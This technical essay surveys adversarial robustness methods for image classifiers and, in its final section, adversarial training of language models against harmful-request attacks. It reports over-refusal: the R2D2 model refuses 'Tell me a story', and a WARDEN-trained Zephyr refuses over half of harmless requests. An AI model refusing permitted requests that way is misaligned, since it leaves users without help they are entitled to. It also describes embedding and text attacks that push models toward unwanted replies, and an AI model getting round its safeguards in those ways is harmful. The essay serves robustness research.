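| Network and test | When correct | When wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean images | 98.2 | 69.8 |
| Standard, under PGD | 60.2 | 99.8 |
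| Robust, clean images | 85.4 | 43.4 |
| Robust, under AutoAttack | 77.4 | 55.3 |

When the robust network misclassifies a clean image, its top class usually has only a small lead over the next, so the standard network can correct the error. The robust network's correct answers under attack usually have a large lead, so the standard network's mistakes can't overturn them. Choosing between the networks by coin flip doesn't take the size of the lead into account.

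This may also explain why mixing can beat retraining. A TRADES network trained with a middling λ must use one set of weights for both goals, while the mixture keeps a separate network for each and uses confidence to choose between them. Bai and colleagues mixed the TRADES networks trained at λ = 0 and λ = 6 and got a curve well above the networks trained at 0.1 and 0.3. The mixture also reached about 92.5% clean accuracy and 50% under PGD, compared with 89.19% and 53.73% for IAAT.

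The mixture contains two networks, so comparing it with one TRADES network isn't quite fair. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) also trained a larger TRADES network, the same total size as the mixture, and it did no better than the smaller one. They suspect this is because they hadn't adjusted the training settings for the larger network. Extra size alone therefore doesn't produce the gain, but a well-tuned large network might still match or beat the mixture.

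### Asking for a share of the robustness

*MixedNUTS* lets the user choose how much of the robust network's adversarial accuracy to keep. It also widens the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers by transforming the robust network's scores with a three-parameter formula. The formula pushes low scores towards zero and raises the rest to a power, between 2.7 and 4 in the main experiments. This increases the lead of a label whose score stands out and moves two labels with close scores towards a tie. The standard network contributes only its chosen label, with a probability of 100%.

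The user sets a share β, such as 98.5%, and the method does the rest:

1. Attack the robust network on about 1,000 images and record its smallest lead on each image where it stays correct.
2. For each of 512 combinations of the three parameters, find the lead that a share β of these images reach or exceed. Call it m.
3. Count the clean images that the robust network gets wrong with a lead of at least m. The standard network can't correct these, so keep the combination with the fewest.
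4. Set α to 1/(1 + m), which makes the required lead equal to m.

The attack took about an hour for CIFAR-100 and just under three hours for ImageNet on one graphics processor. The search over combinations takes less than ten seconds on a laptop, so trying another β adds little time.

The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture. The last column gives the accuracy a coin would have under attack at the same clean accuracy as *MixedNUTS*.

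| Dataset | Standard | Robust | MixedNUTS | Coin, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% / 0% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% / 0% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 21.9% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% / 0% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% | 38.6% |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture recovers about half of the lost clean accuracy and gives up less than one percentage point under attack.

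The mixture also comes close to the level requested. Bai and colleagues asked for 98.5% of the robust network's adversarial accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets and 99% on ImageNet. Those targets were 70.0%, 42.0% and 59.0%, and they measured 69.7%, 41.8% and 58.5%. All three results are slightly low, perhaps because step 1 attacks the robust network alone and the final test attacks the mixture. Still, they are within half a percentage point of the targets, which is much closer than anyone has shown with a radius or a loss weight. Bai and colleagues report these comparisons only for high values of β, so it is unclear how close the result would be at 50%.

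The level means something different here than it does for Rice and colleagues or Robey and colleagues. Asking for 98.5% keeps full worst-case protection for most of the images that had it and may remove it from the rest, rather than making each image resist 98.5% of perturbations. That may be fine for someone who cares about the total number of successful attacks, but it is less attractive if an attacker can choose which image to attack.

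The mixture also requires a network that is already robust, and can't be expected to be more robust than that network. Running both networks adds 25% to the computation per image on CIFAR-10 and doubles it on ImageNet.

### How to attack a mixture

Testing a mixture is harder than testing a single network, because an attack on one network may not work on the mixture. Bai and colleagues found that perturbations aimed at the robust network alone are often harmless to the standard one, so an evaluator who used only those would overestimate the mixture's robustness. The attack has to follow the gradient of the mixed output through both networks.

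In *MixedNUTS* that gradient is partly missing. The standard network contributes only a label, which doesn't change when a pixel changes slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The formula that pushes low scores towards zero also flattens the gradient of the robust network. An ordinary gradient attack would therefore have too little gradient to follow, and testing with one would overstate the mixture's robustness.

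To attack the mixture, Bai and colleagues built a smooth stand-in for it. The stand-in replaces the standard network's label with its ordinary probabilities and relies mostly on the robust network's original scores. The attack follows the stand-in's gradient, but counts as a success only if the real mixture misclassifies the image. On CIFAR-100, the measured accuracy was 41.80%. When they left out the robust network's original scores, it was 42.97%, and AutoAttack's gradient-free random search then broke 12 images that the gradient attacks had missed. With the full stand-in, it broke none. Comparing the two kinds of attack is a useful check for any defence, because a random search should not succeed where a working gradient attack fails.

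The problem grows if α varies. In adaptive smoothing, a third network sets α for each image, low for images that seem clean and high for images that seem attacked. In principle, a perfect choice of α would make the mixture right whenever either network is right. But the attacker can try to fool the third network too, so Bai and colleagues added a term to AutoAttack that pushes α down. Their CIFAR-100 mixture had 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% accuracy under attack. With the same two networks and without further training, *MixedNUTS* had clean accuracy 2.1 points lower and accuracy under attack 3.1 points higher.

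### Noise and a majority vote

The adversarial accuracies so far are only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues popularised in 2019, gives a guarantee. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this vote and derives worst-case protection from the classifier's performance on random noise.

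Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and p the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label. An attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance r. The guarantee is based on the most that this move could reduce p for any classifier.

1. For any noisy copy, let u be its distance from the original image, measured in the direction of the attack. Moving the image makes copies with low u less likely and copies with high u more likely. The change depends only on u.
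2. The classifier is therefore most vulnerable if it gives the winning label exactly to the copies with the lowest u. Those copies must have total probability p, so they are the ones with u below σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is again the quantile function of the standard normal distribution.
3. After the attack, u is larger by r on average. The probability of staying below the same threshold is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function.
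4. The label keeps its majority while this probability is above one half, which is the case as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 2.326, or about 0.58, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Share of noisy copies with the winning label | Guaranteed radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.58 |
| 99.9% | 0.77 |
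| 99.9999% | 1.19 |

On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 0.25 × √3072, or 13.9. The guaranteed radius of 0.58 is only about 4.2% of that, the same fraction as in the linear model. An ordinary deep network has no such guarantee, because a thin region where it predicts the wrong label can reach right up to the image. In a vote, very few of the noisy copies fall in such a region, so it can't change the result.

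The standard attack on CIFAR-10 may change every pixel value by 8/255, which gives a length of up to 1.74. A guarantee of 0.58 covers such attacks only up to about 2.7/255.

Since p isn't known exactly, it has to be estimated from the votes. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which guarantees a radius of 0.62. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computation and, even if they all get the same label, increases the radius by only about half, to 0.95.

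For a given p, doubling σ doubles the guaranteed radius, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p. Even σ = 0.25 is strong noise, eight times the usual 8/255, and the classifier must be trained on such noise to reach a high p. Bai and colleagues point out that smoothing can lower both clean and adversarial accuracy, and that in the extreme the vote returns the same label for every image. They also note that smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged, since noise centred on the image doesn't move a flat boundary.

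A user can therefore choose σ to suit a target radius. For a radius of 0.5 and a realistic p of 99%, σ has to be at least 0.21. The user can't set the accuracy in advance, because it depends on how many images reach that p, which has to be measured.

Smoothing also works with mixing. Bai and colleagues prove that a mixture keeps a guarantee if its robust part has one with enough of a lead. When the robust part is a vote, the required lead of (1 − α)/α means that the winning label needs a share of at least 1/(2α) of the noisy copies instead of one half. The guaranteed radius becomes

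σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2α)))

At σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 0.58 for the vote alone, 0.50 at α = 0.8 and 0.34 at α = 0.6, and there is no guarantee at α = 0.5. A user can therefore calculate how much a given α would reduce the guaranteed radius for any single image before running the mixture.

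## How cheap can the training be made?

Most ways of setting a robustness level between the average and the worst case need at least one run of adversarial training, and some need a run for every level. The computation each run takes therefore limits how many levels anyone can try. With ten attack steps, PGD training takes about eleven times as much computation as standard training. One-step attacks reduce this to about twice as much, but networks trained on them can suddenly lose all their robustness to stronger attacks.

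### Counting passes through the network

A forward pass computes the loss on an image. A backward pass computes the gradient and takes roughly twice as much work. The table lists the number of passes per image for one weight update and the total work as a multiple of that for a standard update.

| Training method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 1 |
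| Noise, one draw | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PGD, K steps | K + 1 | K + 1 | 11 at K = 10 |
| CVaR, M draws and T threshold steps | M × T | M | 20 at M = 20, T = 1; 80 at T = 10 |
| Path sampling, m samples of L steps | m × (L + 1) | m × (L + 1) | 75 at m = 25, L = 2 |
| AT-PR, R candidates of K steps | R × K + 1, plus a boundary search | R × K + 1 | 51 at R = 5, K = 10, plus the search |
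| Probabilistic Adversarial Training, 100 steps | 101 | 101 | 101 |

The CVaR row assumes that the weight update reuses the losses from the last threshold step. The path-sampling figure is for the MNIST training runs of Rice and colleagues. An update with the settings they used to evaluate CIFAR-10 networks (50 samples of 10 steps) would take as much computation as 550 standard updates.

Zhang and colleagues measured the time per epoch (one pass through the training data) for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The counts predict the measured times well if standard training takes 3 seconds per epoch.

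| Training method | Predicted seconds | Measured seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 3 |
| Noise | 3 | 3 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 33 | 30 |
| CVaR, 20 draws | 60 at T = 1; 240 at T = 10 | 61 |
| AT-PR, 5 candidates | 153, plus the search | 160 |

Small differences mean little because the times are rounded. A time of 3 seconds could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5, which makes the predictions uncertain by about a sixth. TRADES took 25 seconds, less than PGD training, although it needs extra passes on the clean images. PGD training took 8 to 13 times as long as standard training on the five vision transformers in the benchmark.

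Standard training would take 5 minutes for the benchmark's 100 epochs, PGD training 50 minutes, CVaR training about 1 hour 40 minutes and AT-PR nearly four and a half hours. For Probabilistic Adversarial Training, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir report about 7 minutes per epoch on a different GPU, which would be nearly 12 hours for 100 epochs. They list the computation required as a limitation, because their attack starts from noise and needs more steps than one that starts from the image.

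### Is CVaR training cheaper than adversarial training?

Robey and colleagues say that CVaR training balances the average and the worst case "at a considerably lower computational cost" than adversarial training. In *PRBench*, however, CVaR training took twice as long as PGD adversarial training.

Robey and colleagues argue that the CVaR threshold is much easier to find than the worst perturbation. But each step of their threshold search needs a forward pass on each of 20 new perturbations. A CVaR training update therefore takes at least as much compute as 20 standard updates, compared with 11 for 10-step PGD training, and more threshold steps widen the gap.

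The benchmark's 61 seconds is consistent with a single threshold step. It is also consistent with code that reuses the same 20 draws at every threshold step, since the losses then stay the same and searching for the threshold adds almost no time. The published algorithm uses ten steps with new draws, which should have taken about four minutes per epoch.

The original claim is more plausible if the 20 draws run in parallel. They don't depend on each other, so a processor with spare capacity could handle them all at once, while PGD has to finish one step before it starts the next. That would save time but not computation, and it did not save enough time in the benchmark.

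A better implementation could also skip most of the backward passes. At ρ = 5%, only the worst of the 20 draws should influence the weights. Twenty forward passes would identify it, and one more forward and backward pass would give the weight update. Together these would take about as much compute as 7.7 standard updates. PGD training needs more than that, but noise training needs only one standard update and did better than CVaR on random perturbations in *PRBench*.

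### Using each gradient twice

PGD training wastes part of its work. A backward pass can give the gradient for the pixels and the gradient for the weights together, but PGD uses only the pixel gradient during the attack and only the weight gradient in the update. Shafahi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use both:

1. Take a batch of images and add the perturbation left over from the previous batch.
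2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep the gradients for the weights and for the pixels.
3. Update the weights with one gradient and the perturbation with the other, clipping the perturbation to the radius as usual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same images, m times in all.

With m = 8, each image gets eight attack steps and the network gets eight weight updates, using the compute of eight standard updates. Shafahi and colleagues then divide the number of epochs by eight, so the whole run takes about as much compute as standard training. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes the method as an attempt to reproduce PGD's repeated steps with single backward passes.

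The reuse makes the attack slightly out of date, because the weights change between computing the pixel gradient and training on the new perturbation. The network also sees the same images eight times in a row, so its training data varies less from one update to the next.

### One step from a random start

FGSM training is the older shortcut. It replaces the ten steps of PGD with one step of full size, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way could fail against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, revived the method with a small change:

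1. Start from a random perturbation inside the set.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel by 10/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip the perturbation to the radius of 8/255.
4. Update the weights on the perturbed image.

"Fast is better than free" reports training a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes, while free adversarial training had needed about ten hours to reach the same level. Part of the speedup came from techniques such as faster learning-rate schedules and lower-precision arithmetic, which also speed up the other methods. Replacing a ten-step attack with a single-step one reduces the computation per training update from that of 11 standard updates to that of 2.

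Accuracy under PGD depended heavily on the step size. It was about 46% with a step of 10/255 and zero with a step of 16/255.

### Why one-step training collapses

Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. According to *SORA* (2026), accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to zero within a few epochs, while accuracy under FGSM rises quickly. Clean accuracy stays high, as *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) notes, so someone watching only the training loss would think training was going well.

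FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss rises in a straight line to the edge of the perturbation set. Training can lower the loss at the point FGSM picks either by making the network robust or by bending the loss surface. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 0.1 at the clean image, climbs to 5 at a distance of 4/255, and falls back to 0.1 at 8/255. The gradient at the clean image points uphill, but FGSM takes the full step of 8/255 and lands past the peak, where the loss is 0.1. PGD, with steps of 2/255, reaches the peak after two steps.

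Training on FGSM examples doesn't penalize such a peak. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim et al., 2021) found this kind of distortion in collapsed networks, which withstood the full FGSM step but failed on smaller steps in the same direction. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) showed that the problem isn't limited to deep networks by producing it in a network with a single convolutional layer.

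More recent papers describe what the network learns in place of robustness. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the network responds to the pattern instead of the picture. On this account, the network overfits to the FGSM perturbation, which acts as the planted pattern. That would explain why accuracy under FGSM rises during the collapse, since the attack supplies the pattern.

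*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and lorries. These features and the robustness disappear together, which doesn't establish that one loss causes the other. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a drift of the weights. These accounts may all describe the same event, because a network that has learned to bend its loss surface must have changed its weights and its features.

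The collapse is at least easy to detect by running PGD on a few hundred images after each epoch, which takes little compute. If accuracy on the attacked images drops suddenly, training should return to an earlier set of weights.

### Keeping the loss surface straight

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start does not reliably prevent the collapse, and that its main effect is to make the perturbations smaller. From a random start between −8 and 8 (in units of 1/255), an upward step of 10 followed by clipping to the same range leaves an average change of 6.9, whereas plain FGSM always changes a pixel by 8. A smaller perturbation stays closer to the region where the loss is roughly linear, but this advantage disappears at larger radii.

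Their own remedy, gradient alignment, penalises bending directly. It adds to the FGSM loss a multiple of

1 − cosine of the angle between the gradient at x and the gradient at x + η

where η is a random perturbation from the set. If the gradient points the same way everywhere in the set, the cosine is 1 and the penalty is zero. In the example with the peak, the gradient points uphill at the clean image and in the opposite direction at 6/255, so the cosine between them is −1 and the penalty is 2.

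The penalty contains gradients, so training has to differentiate the network twice, which takes extra passes. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge et al., 2022) avoids this with N-FGSM, which adds noise of up to twice the radius, takes an FGSM step from the noisy image, and doesn't clip the result. At a radius of 8/255, a pixel can change by up to 24/255 during training. The paper reports that N-FGSM matches or beats gradient alignment with about a third of the compute. Like plain FGSM, it needs only two forward and two backward passes.

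Many other remedies change one part of the FGSM step:

- the starting point, with perturbations saved from earlier in training or a single perturbation that works on many images;
- the step size, which a method from 2025 sets for each image from the similarity between the random noise and the gradient;
- the loss, with a penalty on "abnormal" examples, for which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it;
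- the update, by leaving out pixels whose gradient is close to zero.

*SORA* proposes attacks that use second-order information, which describes how the gradient changes. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* replaces the adversarial loss with a quadratic upper bound and combines this with existing fast methods. There are many variants, each tested with its own settings, so it is hard to tell which is best. *FastAT Benchmark* aims to compare them on equal terms.

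### FGSM training with 43.50% and 0.01% accuracy

Two of the studies of random perturbations include FGSM training as a baseline, and they report very different accuracies under PGD. Robey and colleagues report 84.96% clean accuracy and 43.50% under PGD for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir trained the same architecture on the same dataset and measured 87.16% clean accuracy and 0.01% under PGD. The robustness of their network collapsed, which apparently did not happen in the study by Robey and colleagues.

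The difference may come from the training settings. Robey and colleagues used a weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) seven times as strong, and first reduced the learning rate after 55 epochs instead of 75. A random start or the use of weights from earlier in training could also explain the difference. It may also be due to chance, since each table has only one FGSM-trained network per dataset and architecture.

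FGSM training did worse in Robey and colleagues' other experiments. On MNIST, its accuracy against PGD attacks was 19.34%, compared with 94.45% for PGD training. On SVHN, the FGSM-trained network was more accurate on randomly perturbed images (85.55%) than on clean ones (80.69%), so it had adapted to perturbed images at the expense of clean ones.

The possibility of a collapse also explains how the nearly equal example weights of Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir could raise one FGSM-trained network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 42.63%. If training is close to the point of collapse, a tiny change in the example weights can alter the parameter updates enough to avoid it. The weighting isn't a dependable remedy, because the weighted networks still had at most 0.02% accuracy under PGD in the other three combinations of dataset and architecture.

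A collapsed network can still do much better than a standard one on random perturbations. The table gives PR in per cent for the four unweighted FGSM networks, which all had at most 0.01% accuracy under PGD.

| Dataset and network | PR at 0.1, standard | PR at 0.1, FGSM | PR at 0.2, standard | PR at 0.2, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 49.82 | 88.88 | 16.36 | 59.91 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 56.99 | 79.79 | 20.85 | 21.04 |
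| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 27.45 | 64.50 | 7.08 | 21.62 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 25.51 | 39.19 | 6.24 | 5.26 |

The ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 looks even better when misclassified images are counted as failures. At a noise scale of 0.1, it classifies about 77.5% of perturbed images correctly, nearly matching the PGD-trained network's 78.1%. The gap widens at 0.2, where it gets 52.2% right and the PGD-trained network gets 63.2%.

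A collapsed network is better described as having some average-case robustness and no measurable worst-case robustness than as having intermediate robustness. Its accuracy on random perturbations is well above zero and its worst-case accuracy is zero. That is intermediate in one sense, but it is also true of the standard network and of every noise-trained network in *PRBench*.

The collapse also doesn't provide a way to choose a level of robustness. The training was meant to produce worst-case robustness, and the amount of average-case robustness left after the collapse varied widely. On CIFAR-100 with a WRN-50-2, PR over all images at 0.1 was about 20%, barely above the standard network's 18%. Noise training produces average-case robustness more predictably, with half the computation per update.

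### Replacing the attack with a penalty

If one-step training works only where the loss is close to a straight line, it may be possible to do without the attack altogether. For a small perturbation δ, calculus gives

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g · δ

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and g · δ is the sum of each pixel's gradient times its change. If every pixel can change by at most ε, the worst choice is to move each one by the full ε in the direction of its gradient. The highest loss is then about

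ℓ(x) + ε × (sum of the absolute values of g)

Adding this penalty to the loss on clean images is called gradient regularisation, and for small radii it approximates adversarial training. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in the gradient of a CIFAR-10 image has size 0.01. The sizes add up to 30.7, so the penalty is 0.24 at a radius of 2/255 and 0.96 at 8/255.

The weight on the penalty is the radius. Under the same approximation, Goodfellow and colleagues' equal mixture of clean and FGSM losses gives a penalty with half that weight. For small perturbations, halving the radius therefore has the same effect as giving the adversarial loss half the total weight. The two ways of setting a robustness level differ only where the loss surface curves.

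The approximation also gives a formula for the tilted loss, which weights random perturbations by the exponential of t times their loss. For uniform noise and a straight-line loss, the penalty becomes

(1/t) × sum over pixel values of log( sinh(tεg) / (tεg) )

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. The penalty goes to zero as t does, and approaches the full adversarial penalty as t grows. In the example at 8/255, it reaches half the full penalty only at a t of about 14,000. Random draws could not estimate the tilted loss at such a value, but the formula needs nothing beyond the gradient. It would make a cheap experiment in training at a chosen tilt, at least for small radii.

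Exact gradient regularisation requires differentiating twice, as gradient alignment does. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, avoid this by measuring the slope from two nearby points. In the version for pixel-wise limits, let s be the sign of the gradient and h a short distance. The training loss is then

ℓ(x) + ε × [ ℓ(x + hs) − ℓ(x) ] / h

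At h = ε, the two ℓ(x) terms cancel and only the FGSM loss remains. FGSM training is gradient regularisation with a very coarse measurement of the slope, so it can miss a peak. In the earlier example, measuring the slope over 8/255 gives a loss of 0.1, while measuring it over 1/255 gives 9.9 if the loss climbs evenly to the peak. A short h detects this peak but would miss one that started further from the image.

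Finlay and Oberman trained ImageNet networks in 33 hours on four consumer graphics processors and reported robustness competitive with adversarial training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compared a gradient penalty with adversarial training that used three-step PGD attacks. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack was 52% with the penalty and 56% with adversarial training, and the penalty needed 60% as much computation.

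They found that the result depends on the network's activation functions, the nonlinear functions between its layers. Smooth functions, common in vision transformers, worked far better than the older ReLU, which consists of two straight pieces. A ReLU network is linear within regions separated by kinks, so the gradient at the image can be a poor guide to the loss on the other side of a kink.

A network can also lower the penalty by becoming more confident instead of more robust, because very confident networks have tiny cross-entropy gradients. These tiny gradients can make PGD overstate the network's robustness, so results for this method need to be checked with AutoAttack.

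## Can language models be trained to a chosen level of robustness?

Training methods for image classifiers make small changes to pixel values, but text can't be changed by such small amounts. Language models also fail differently, by giving harmful or unwanted replies rather than wrong labels. Researchers have adapted adversarial training to language models without using much compute, and they can adjust its severity. A method from September 2026 also lets the user choose how much weight to give the worst outputs. Training a model to a stated failure probability, such as one in a million, is much harder, because measuring a rate that low by ordinary sampling takes too much compute.

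### What replaces the perturbation set?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. It usually draws each token at random according to probabilities it computes. Anyone who changes a prompt must add or replace whole tokens. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes one common perturbation set, which contains every token sequence of a fixed length that an attacker could add to the prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible sequences of twenty tokens.

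Researchers have not agreed on a radius for text, because the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" can reverse a request, and a paraphrase can preserve its meaning while changing nearly every word.

The average case is the failure rate over a stated distribution of prompts, including the randomness in the replies. The worst case is the prompt most likely to cause a failure. Counting every prompt that could cause a failure would be too strict, because a model that samples its replies gives almost any text some tiny probability.

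### Repeated tries

If each try fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows this for p = 1 in 10,000.

| Tries | Probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

With one try, the probability of failure is p, which is the average case. As the number of tries n grows, the probability of at least one failure approaches 1 for any p above zero, so only a model with p = 0 passes in the limit. The number of tries therefore sets a level of robustness between the average case and the worst case, and it is easy to interpret. A developer who expects a million tries and accepts a 1% chance of any failure needs p to be about one in 100 million.

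Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own failure probability, so the formula becomes

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

They found that this total can be high even when each query rarely causes a failure. Deployed models answer billions of queries a day, so very small failure probabilities add up.

Two models with the same average failure rate can respond very differently to repeated prompts. If one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time it is given any prompt, repeating a prompt 10,000 times has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure. If another model always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest, repeating a randomly chosen prompt will almost never cause a failure, but someone who knows a prompt that fails needs only one try. The formula also assumes independent tries, so it can understate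 the risk from an attacker who learns from each refusal.

The formula would work badly as a training loss for individual prompts. At n = 10,000, a prompt that fails 1% of the time is practically certain to fail at least once, and lowering its failure rate to 0.9% barely changes that. Gradient descent would therefore do little to reduce failures on that prompt and would mainly reduce them on prompts that fail less often.

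### Adversarial training without searching over text

The most direct form of adversarial training searches for a damaging prompt before each weight update. R2D2, an early method of this kind, needs thousands of passes through the network to find one. Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search by attacking the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network looks up for each token. One training step works like this:

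1. Take a harmful request, an unwanted reply to it and a safe reply. The safe reply is always "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. Take ten gradient steps that change the embeddings of the request to make the unwanted reply more likely. Keep the change to each token's embedding within a radius ε.
3. Update the weights to make the safe reply more likely and the unwanted reply less likely, given the changed embeddings.
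4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

This method, called CAT, is essentially PGD training applied to embeddings instead of pixels. A second version, CAPO, compares the model being trained with the original model and does not need ordinary conversations as training data.

Most of the changed embeddings match no token, so nobody could type them. The method therefore works only if robustness to these changes carries over to real text. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under a text attack. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated this from only four models. Their direct tests on text are better evidence. On Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, one automated attack succeeded on 10% of harmful requests after CAT and on 40% after R2D2.

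These tests used 40 requests, so 10% means the attack succeeded on four. Even a model that resists an attack on all 40 could have a true failure rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. A test of this size can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a hundred from one in a million.

One weight update took 3.2 seconds with CAPO or CAT, compared with 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2. Over a full training run, CAPO needed about 300 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, and CAT about 700 times fewer. Training with a single-step attack gave similar robustness but left the model slightly less useful.

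### Does the radius set the level?

Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma, a model with two billion weights, using different values of ε and of a second setting that controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour. The resulting models ranged from a robust one that was no longer useful to one slightly more useful than the original and less robust. Models trained with a larger ε were more robust but scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

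The radius thus controls robustness, much as it does for image classifiers, but it is harder to interpret. Xhonneux and colleagues measured the radius, ε, relative to the average size of a model's embeddings and used values between 0.05 and 0.1 in their main experiments. There is no known way to translate a radius of 0.05 into a set of prompts or a failure rate.

MMLU can also miss some of the usefulness that a model loses in robustness training. Researchers usually run it without chat formatting, and a model may refuse far more often with it. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It had learned to refuse commands because the harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a test of 40 harmless requests in the same style. Their own models refused these much less often than the R2D2 model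 did.

### Perturbing the hidden activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs a network's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb the activations at four evenly spaced layers, each with its own radius. They expected this to work better than changing the input because activations represent more abstract features of the text.

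They combined the method with embedding attacks and compared it with ordinary refusal training on Llama-3-8B. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 14.3% to 3.3%. The MMLU score fell from 63.9% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. On an older Llama model, the combined method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Counting passes doesn't account for how many can run in parallel, so it can exaggerate the practical saving.

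Sheshadri and colleagues tried several radii and kept the ones that worked best, rather than using the radius to reach a chosen level of robustness. Abbas and Petrova (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, later found that latent adversarial training made a Llama model more resistant to attacks derived from other models but more vulnerable to attacks derived from its own activations.

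### What the 2026 methods change

By 2026, researchers were mostly refining embedding attacks. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that adversarially trained models still fail on simple rewordings of harmful requests. They attribute this to training prompts that cover too little of what people might write. They use a second language model to generate many more prompts and apply the embedding attack to those too. They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods.

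*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) adds a penalty on the embeddings and reports a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness. Changing the weight on the penalty from 0 to 1 made little difference to either, although the weight would be a natural way to choose a level of robustness.

WARDEN, introduced in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the softened losses used for images. It keeps the embedding attack but changes how training averages over prompts. An imaginary adversary may give more weight to the prompts with the highest losses, as long as the relative entropy of the new weights stays within a limit. Apart from a small extra penalty, the resulting loss is the entropic value at risk.

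The adversary chooses among training prompts whose embeddings have already undergone a worst-case attack. The average-case end of the loss is therefore ordinary adversarial training, although Zhang, Birrell and colleagues describe the loss as ranging from average-case to worst-case training.

The table gives the average success rate over four types of attack and the share of harmless requests answered, in per cent. One version of WARDEN recalculates the strength of the reweighting at every step, and the other learns it gradually.

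| Model and training | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.12 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO with WARDEN (recalculated) | 20.63 | 95.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.62 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO with WARDEN (recalculated) | 12.13 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.25 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT with WARDEN (recalculated) | 4.50 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT with WARDEN (learned) | 0 | 65.0 |

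WARDEN halves the success rate of attacks on Mistral-7B with almost no downside. With WARDEN, Zephyr-7B refuses more than half of the harmless requests. The paper discusses needless refusals only for Llama-3-8B, where they are less severe.

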